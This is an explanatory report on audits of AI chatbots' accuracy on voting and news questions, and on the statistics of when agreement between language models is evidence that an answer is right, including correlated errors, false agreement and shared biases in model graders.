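In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were essentially correct but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers dropped to 55%, mostly because answers left out conditions or steps.

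Models often omitted facts they could supply when asked. Utah requires voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule directly, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. A recall test is like the direct question, while writing an article, or a reference answer that must list every condition, is like answering the broader ones.

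In some cases, models from different developers gave the same wrong answer (false agreement). Arizona voters used to have five business days after an election to fix a signature mismatch, but for 2026 they have five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline, so a checker who accepted the majority's answer would have put it in the answer key. de la Fuente and colleagues think this error points to a shortage of current, easily found information rather than to a failure of any one model. On a Pennsylvania question, all six models missed a 2025 court ruling in at least one language and wrote that a wrong or missing date alone could invalidate a mail ballot.

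Search helped, but the kind of source made little difference. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, took 95% and 38% of their citations from government websites.

A second audit ran during the campaigns for the November midterms. The consultancy Dewey, working for the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put popular Google searches about 63 close races to seven chatbots and search tools. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in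 four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but the error rates come from the October sample, and the summary does not give its size.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings NPR published. Anthropic told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. The same objection applies to de la Fuente and colleagues, who used developer interfaces for five of their six models.

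Chatbots may be even less reliable on less prominent elections. According to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, the British think tank Demos found misinformation in 34% of answers about three Scottish constituencies. The misinformation included invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed identification.

### False claims in the question

People also ask chatbots questions that contain errors. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a test in which the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure.

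The models did much better with well-known political falsehoods. de la Fuente and colleagues also asked each model five leading questions per state, on subjects like voting machines and non-citizen voters. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. Journalists had already debunked many of these claims, so the models had plenty of published corrections to draw on. Ballot harvesting in North Carolina was a vaguer subject, and only Grok refuted that claim.

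NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the overall increase therefore came from the chatbots declining fewer questions. Answering more questions also raises the number of errors in recall tests.

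### Asking again on another day

Most audits test each question only once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, describes a benchmark that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed to capture this variation. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which covers balance and the avoidance of misinformation.

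The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. If auditors had asked each question only once, they could have recorded any of these chatbots as right or wrong, depending on the day.

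The choice of questions matters as much as the number of repeats. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false stories then circulating online, and several gave misinformation, in some cases after the charity had published a correction.

### Why the audits' figures differ

Much of the variation between published figures comes from what each audit counts as a fault. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and graded the answers with its own AI judges, which were calibrated to human experts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a failure rate of 90% on elections, but that figure covers bias and choice of sources as well as accuracy, and about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

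| Audit | Broader measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | 45% had any significant issue | 20% had a significant accuracy issue |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting, in English | 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% were outdated or inaccurate |
| Gardner, voting logistics | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Forum AI, elections, from Bloomberg Government | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |

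The narrower measure is the better guide to errors in an answer key when the reference answer is a single date or name. If a reference answer has to list every requirement, an omission is also an error, so the broader measure is closer to the real risk.

The samples are also too small to rank models with similar scores. Each model's English score in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* is based on 150 answers. Even if those answers were independent random draws, a score of 64% would have a margin of error of about eight points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is well outside that margin, but the order of the four lowest models could be due to chance. The researchers also picked states with recent legal changes and disputes, so the models' error rates in the study are probably higher than the national average.

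Testers can use larger samples if they give up some realism. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, generated more than 22,000 synthetic questions about public services and matched them to answers on the government's website. This gives tighter estimates, but real users may ask about other things and phrase their questions differently.

The products keep changing, so an audit's results can go out of date however large its sample. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, and OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 by the time the results came out. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of an election study, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for election questions in private browsing mode and showed only links.

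## When agreement is evidence: the probability theory

Agreement between models usually makes an answer more likely to be right, though it can mislead. In the June 2026 voting test, five of the six models gave the same outdated deadline for Arizona. The size of the increase depends on how accurate the models are, how strongly their errors are correlated, and how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. When two models that are each right 80% of the time agree, their answer is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 91% of the time if the errors overlap heavily. For models that are right 40% of the time, the figures are 57% and 49%.

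### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each voter is right with the same probability *a*, which is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right does not change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

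A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are, which has probability

*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*).

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This rises to 94.2% with five models and 98.0% with nine.

Now suppose the models are independent on only half of the questions, and on the other half they are all right or all wrong together. Each model is still right 80% of the time on each half, but the majority of three is right only 84.8% of the time overall, the average of 89.6% on the first half and 80% on the second. Extra models help only on the first half, so even a huge panel would be right no more than 90% of the time.

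Voters can be dependent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, many of the jurors will be wrong together. Similarly, language models trained separately have many of the same web pages in their training data.

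One way to repair the theorem is to assume that votes are independent once the shared evidence is fixed. But the proof then requires each voter to be right more than half the time whatever the evidence is, which fails when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence, as long as evidence that is helpful to a given degree is at least as common as evidence that is misleading to the same degree. Reliability still rises with group size, but only towards a limit, which is the probability that the shared evidence favours the truth plus half the probability that it favours neither side.

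For example, suppose the shared evidence is good on seven questions in eight, and each model answers those correctly 90% of the time. On the eighth question the evidence is misleading, and each model is right 10% of the time. Each model is then right on 80% of all questions. A majority vote of three models is right on 85.4%, and the figure for larger panels approaches 87.5%, the share of questions with good evidence.

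### How often two models are wrong together

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of two models. For each question, let *E*₁ be 1 if the first model is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. The chance that both are wrong is the average of the product *E*₁*E*₂. The covariance of the two errors is this average minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

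chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to false claims that two models judge true or false. A model can be wrong about such a claim only by calling it true, so whenever both models are wrong, they are in false agreement.

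The error rates alone limit how large the overlap can be. It cannot exceed the smaller error rate, and if the two rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ chance that both are wrong ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims. If instead the better model is wrong only on claims the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%. The overlap can therefore vary tenfold while each model's accuracy stays the same.

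This range matters to a tester who uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because disagreement exposes only the errors that the two do not share. If the errors were independent, the weaker model in this example would disagree with 90% of the better model's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong on about 2.5% of the claims. The weaker model then exposes only about half of the better model's mistakes, and at the upper Fréchet bound it exposes none.

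A less correlated model is not always a better checker, because it may also be less accurate. Suppose the tester replaces the model that errs 5% of the time with one that errs 15% of the time, and the correlation drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The share of claims on which both models are wrong stays almost the same, at 2.6%.

### The chance that an agreed answer is right

When a question has several possible wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Let *s* be the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls *s* error agreement and measures it separately from how often both models are wrong.

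Suppose both models have accuracy *a*. The formula above then gives

both right: *R* = *a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*)

both wrong: *W* = (1 − *a*)² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*).

The models agree if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

*R* / (*R* + *sW*).

On a multiple-choice question with four options, *s* is one third if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. With independent errors and 80% accuracy, *R* is 0.64 and *W* is 0.04, so an agreed answer is right 98% of the time. When two real models are both wrong, they give the same answer more often than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an *s* of about 0.6 on HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. At the same accuracy, with *s* at 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors, an agreed answer is right 91% of the time.

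| Accuracy of each model | ρ = 0, *s* = 1/3 | ρ = 0.5, *s* = 1/3 | ρ = 0, *s* = 0.6 | ρ = 0.5, *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| 40% | 57% | 64% | 43% | 49% |

At 80% accuracy, correlation and shared wrong answers both weaken the evidence, but at 40%, correlation alone makes an agreed answer more likely to be right. This is because correlation adds the same amount to *R* and *W*, which increases *R* by a larger proportion when *R* is smaller. The drop from 57% to 49% therefore comes entirely from the models choosing the same wrong answers.

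Correlation also makes models agree more often. At 80% accuracy, agreement rises from 65% of questions in the first column of the table to 79% in the last. At 40% accuracy, it rises from 28% to 57%. A tester who saw only the agreement rates could easily mistake the correlated pair for the more reliable one.

If a test-writer keeps only the questions on which two 80%-accurate models agree, about 2% of the answer key will be wrong in the first case and 9% in the last. In the earlier example of a faulty key, an error rate of 3.8% was enough for the weaker model to overtake the stronger one.

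### Hard questions and questions with few possible answers

With independent errors, the odds that an agreed answer is right are

(*a* / (1 − *a*))² / *s*.

At 80% accuracy, the odds that a single model's answer is right are 4 to 1, and squaring them gives 16 to 1 before dividing by *s*. At 40% accuracy, the odds start at 2 to 3, and squaring lowers them to 4 to 9. Agreement then counts in the answer's favour only if dividing by *s* raises the odds enough, which happens when there are many possible wrong answers. The next table assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers.

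| Type of question | *s* | Agreed answer right, 40% accuracy | Agreed answer right, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 31% | 94% |
| Four options | 1/3 | 57% | 98% |
| Ten options | 1/9 | 80% | 99.3% |
| A year within a given century | 1/99 | 98% | 99.9% |

If two models independently answer a yes-or-no question that each gets right only 40% of the time, agreement lowers the chance that their answer is right from 40% to 31%. If they independently choose the same year from a hundred possible years, they are very probably right, because two wrong guesses would rarely match.

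A test's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose that two models are right 95% of the time on the easy half of a four-option test and 40% of the time on the hard half, and that their errors are independent on every question. About 10% of the answers they agree on are wrong, and 99% of those wrong answers are in the hard half. Someone who knew only the average accuracy of 67.5% and assumed independence would expect 7% to be wrong. Across the whole test, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.34, entirely because both models are less accurate on the same questions.

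But wrong answers are seldom spread evenly. Arizona could have set many deadlines, yet the models that were wrong all gave the old one. Open numerical questions can also have one especially tempting wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes a physics problem about a particle accelerator in which all four models made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key has 3,536.

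Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out how much agreement is enough to show that an answer is right when one model answers the same question many times. They drew the same data in different chart styles and asked a model the same question about each chart. Suppose no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/*L* of the model's wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can make up more than 1/*L* of all its answers, so an answer with a larger share must be right, given enough repetitions to measure the shares. The threshold is one half if *L* is 2, but if *L* is 1, all the errors may fall on one answer, and no amount of agreement is enough.

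On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the three models Khanbayov and Kurban tested had median *L* values between 1.33 and 1.50. These values put the typical threshold between 67% and 75%, and it is higher where errors are more concentrated. Measuring *L* requires questions with known answers, so a tester has to estimate it on one set of questions and assume that it holds on another.

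### Effective votes

For larger panels, a simple way to express correlation is to ask how many independent voters would carry as much information. Suppose *n* models have equally variable errors, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance for a single model. For independent voters it would be 1/*n* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

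effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or district tend to give similar answers. As *n* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 9 models | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to nine models from seven families. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as only 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

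How often a majority of three or more models is right depends on how their errors are distributed among them, as well as on the number of effective votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with three advisers. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the error correlation is 0.52, so the three have about 1.5 effective votes. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for three equally accurate independent advisers.

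When all three advisers in this panel agree, though, they are right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for independent advisers. A panel can therefore reach accurate answers by voting even if agreement among its members is a poor check for mistakes.

Liu gives a formula for the most dangerous case, in which every model gives the same wrong answer. It assumes that difficulty varies between questions according to a beta distribution, and that the models are independent once the difficulty is fixed. Let *w* be the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. Two wrong models then both give it with probability *w*², which corresponds to *s* above if they coincide on no other wrong answer. With *k* = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all *n* models give this answer is

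*w*ⁿ × the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1.

If four models each have 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, *k* is 1, and the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 × 0.8, or 7.0%. With independent errors it would be 0.16%. If *w*² is 0.6, then *w*⁴ is 0.36, and all four give the same wrong answer on 2.5% of questions. By the same reasoning, all four are right on about 64%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 96% of the time, compared with 91% when two models agree.

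Liu tested a refined version of these predictions, which allows for several popular wrong answers, against real results on seven benchmarks. On average, the predicted accuracy of the panel's most common answer was within 2.8 percentage points of its actual accuracy.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

If models are right more than half the time and their errors are independent, each further model that agrees makes an answer more likely to be right. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that further agreement among witnesses can instead make their answer less likely to be right if there is a small chance of a hidden fault that affects all of them.

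Their main example is a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But suppose 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those, witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Suppose also that guilt and innocence are equally likely before any witness testifies.

If three witnesses all identify the suspect, the probability of guilt is 94%. A fourth identification lowers it to 92%, and after ten it is only 59%. Ten witnesses would be very unlikely to all identify even a guilty suspect in a fair line-up, so the line-up was most likely biased, in which case their agreement is not evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues relate this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

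The same calculation works for models. Suppose models are right 80% of the time on four-option questions and their errors are independent, except that on 1% of questions a mistake in widely copied web pages leads each model to the same wrong answer 90% of the time. A unanimous answer from three models is then right 98.4% of the time, but one from nine is right only 97.2% of the time. If eight of the nine agree and one dissents, the majority is right 98.7% of the time, so the answer is slightly more trustworthy than if all nine had agreed.

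The reversal happens only if the fault leads a larger share of models to the same wrong answer than would normally give the right one. Here, a faulty web page leads 90% of models to its answer, while models are normally right 80% of the time. If they were normally right 95% of the time, each additional agreeing model would raise confidence. Even then, the fault would cause far more unanimous errors than independent mistakes would. Kohli's nine judges were right in 90.9% of their unanimous verdicts, while the predicted rate under independence was 99.99%.

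### How much disagreement to expect

If a panel's errors really are independent, its members should often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side of a yes-or-no question, so that the split cannot be the mistake of one adviser. With *n* independent advisers, each right with probability *a* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *a*, the chance of a split is

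1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹(*na* + *q*) − *a*ⁿ⁻¹(*nq* + *a*).

The chance that the panel is split approaches 1 as the panel grows, even if the advisers are very accurate. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is split on 61% of questions.

Sasahara and colleagues call this the latent dimension of Condorcet's theorem, because the theorem describes only whether the majority is right, while users see the votes. As the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4*aq*)ⁿᐟ², and the chance of near-unanimity roughly like *a*ⁿ. The two rates are equal when *a* = 4*q*, or 80% accuracy. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, and with six at 60%.

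The size of the majority also matters. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority answer has a 93.8% chance of being right, but if they split 8 to 6, that chance is 84.5%. It is therefore reasonable for a user to trust a narrow vote less.

A tester can treat too little disagreement as a sign of shared errors. Fourteen independent advisers with 70% accuracy should split on about 95% of questions. In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, moderately correlated advisers split on 82.5% and strongly correlated ones on 63%. All fourteen moderately correlated advisers were wrong together on about one question in 2,000, and all fourteen strongly correlated ones on about one in 66. Independent advisers would all be wrong on one in 20 million.

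This check requires an estimate of accuracy, and it can give a false alarm because a mixture of easy and hard questions also reduces the number of splits, even if the advisers are independent on each question. Correlation also does not always reduce splits. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which four positively correlated advisers split on 40% of questions, while independent advisers with the same accuracy would split on 26%.

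### Why votes alone cannot reveal shared errors

A standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the models' accuracy from their votes alone, without any known answers. It can start by treating the majority's answers as provisionally correct. It then estimates each model's error rate against those answers, gives more weight to the models that seem more reliable, and revises the answers, repeating these steps until the estimates settle.

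The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Without that assumption, very different panels can produce the same votes. Suppose three judges assess yes-or-no claims, half of which are true, and err equally often on true and false ones. They all agree on 52% of the claims and split two to one on the rest, with each judge equally likely to be the dissenter. Both panels in this table would produce exactly those votes.

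| | Independent panel | Correlated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 60% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.33 |
| Claims on which all three agree | 52% | 52% |
| Unanimous answer right | 98% | 69% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 60% |

In the correlated panel, all three judges are right on 36% of the claims, two on 24%, one on 24% and none on 16%. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate an accuracy of 80% for both panels, because it attributes all agreement beyond chance to accuracy. Judging more claims would not help, because the two panels would still produce the same pattern of votes. Some later methods allow for dependent errors, but they need other assumptions about how the errors arise.

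Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the method could set an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. When models judged the sentiment of film reviews, the actual rate exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

### A lower bound from contradictory claims

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about the two separately. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

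A model can accept the false claim in two ways. It can accept both claims, which is a contradiction (*C*), or it can accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is a flip (*F*). With subscripts for the two models, the rate of false agreement is

P(*C*₁ and *C*₂) + P(*C*₁ and *F*₂) + P(*F*₁ and *C*₂) + P(*F*₁ and *F*₂).

The first term is the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims, and a tester can measure it directly. The other terms cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound on false agreement, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

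Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model gives a consistent but wrong answer.

No analysis of the same votes can raise the lower bound on false agreement without further assumptions. If both models accept claim A and reject claim B, their votes are the same whether A is true and they are right, or B is true and they share an error. The only guaranteed upper bound is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If that happens in 80 of the 100 pairs, the votes show only that false agreement is between 6% and 80%.

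The floor is also not guaranteed if ambiguous wording makes both claims in a pair true, because models that accept both have then made no mistake. A model that rarely contradicts itself will have a floor near zero, however many errors it shares with others. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset.

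To measure the remaining shared errors, a tester needs some questions with known answers. A few hundred can be enough to estimate accuracy and correlation. The 90% interval for Liu's prediction of panel accuracy was about 3 percentage points wide with 500 labelled mathematics problems, but about 17 points wide with 30 problems from a mathematics competition.

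## Experiments on whether models make the same mistakes

Language models from different developers make the same mistakes much more often than independent models would. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairing models from different families lowers their error correlation but does not reliably reduce false agreement. The causes are less clear, partly because a faulty answer key can make two correct models appear to share an error.

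### The same wrong answers on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. They used stored answers from two leaderboards, both based on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. One leaderboard, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

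For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two wrong answers matched, which is the quantity *s* in the probability calculations above. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match 12.7% of the time. The models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time on average. The rate was higher than random for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

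Models from different companies can make nearly all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no announced link between the two.

They then estimated how the match rate depends on the models' characteristics. On HELM, two models from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation above the average accuracy matched 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 points, having the same base architecture added 7.6, and the same difference in accuracy added 5.0.

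In the third dataset, twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these 1,800 combinations themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models'. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction.

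The overlap was large enough to affect applicants. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt a poor fit for the job, so even accurate models should have rejected many of the same people.

### Graders that share a model's mistakes

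Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate HELM model from each company as a grader, treating its answers as correct and scoring the other models against them. Models less accurate than the grader scored too high, especially those from the same company, because they got credit for repeating its mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because they lost credit whenever they were right and the grader was wrong.

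For example, suppose a grader is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15. The grader therefore gives the weaker model a score of 64, four points too high. Now suppose a stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 76 that the grader also gets right. Both are wrong on six, and they give the same wrong answer on about four of these. The stronger model scores about 80, ten points too low. The measured gap between the weaker and stronger models is about 16 points, when the true gap is 30.

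Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in graders that read written answers without a key. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate. Theirs is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn at random from the two models match. For each question, it is the sum over all options of the product of the probabilities that the two models give to that option. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each question has *k* options, it is

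*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1).

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. In the last section, two models with 80% accuracy and correlated errors agreed on 79% of four-option questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 65%, so the pair's similarity is (79 − 65)/(100 − 65), or 0.40.

Goel and colleagues then had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Nine models, including some of those 39, used their own knowledge to grade the written answers as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

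All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of the difference in scores was deserved, since the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. They caution that this does not prove similarity causes the higher scores. To prove it, they would have to make a model less similar to its grader without making it less capable.

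### Capable models and questions that defeat every model

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. The models a tester would most want as checkers may therefore share the most errors. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

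Newer models still fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all of them would fail only 2.1%. Chen attributes the difference to questions that every model gets wrong. If 5% of questions are like this, adding models cannot bring the share that all of them miss below 5%, and a vote among them cannot produce the right answer to any of those questions.

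The format of a question also affects whether all models get it wrong. Among multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. Chen then removed the options from the same questions, had five models grade the replies, and found 10 of 79 questions that every model failed. When dozens of models choose from a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, even by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer, which matters to anyone who wants models to write an answer key from scratch.

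### Whether a different model family helps

Testers often choose a checker from another developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple factual statements, common misconceptions and film reviews.

The researchers measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to answering "yes". They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true claims from false ones by the model's internal activity. They used two kinds of probe: a mass-mean probe, which compares the model's internal state for a claim with its average states for true and false claims, and a probe based on logistic regression.

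| | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

False agreement here is the share of false claims that both models accept. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors with both probes, but false agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points with one probe and rose by 0.5 with the other. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest would occur even if the errors were independent. False agreement varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore advise testers to measure the accuracy and shared errors of each pair instead of relying on whether the models come from different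 families.

The comparison was flawed because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs. When the researchers left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, the small improvement remained, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

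The researchers also measured how often a claim was false when both models in a pair accepted it. Many models say "yes" too readily, so the researchers raised each model's threshold for accepting claims until it accepted as many as its probe did. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false, compared with less than 3% on the simple factual statements. Each claim was paired with its opposite, so half the claims were false, a much higher share than in most answer keys. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offer it, which may have made them less accurate than in normal use.

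Reading the probes instead of the models' answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were at least as correlated.

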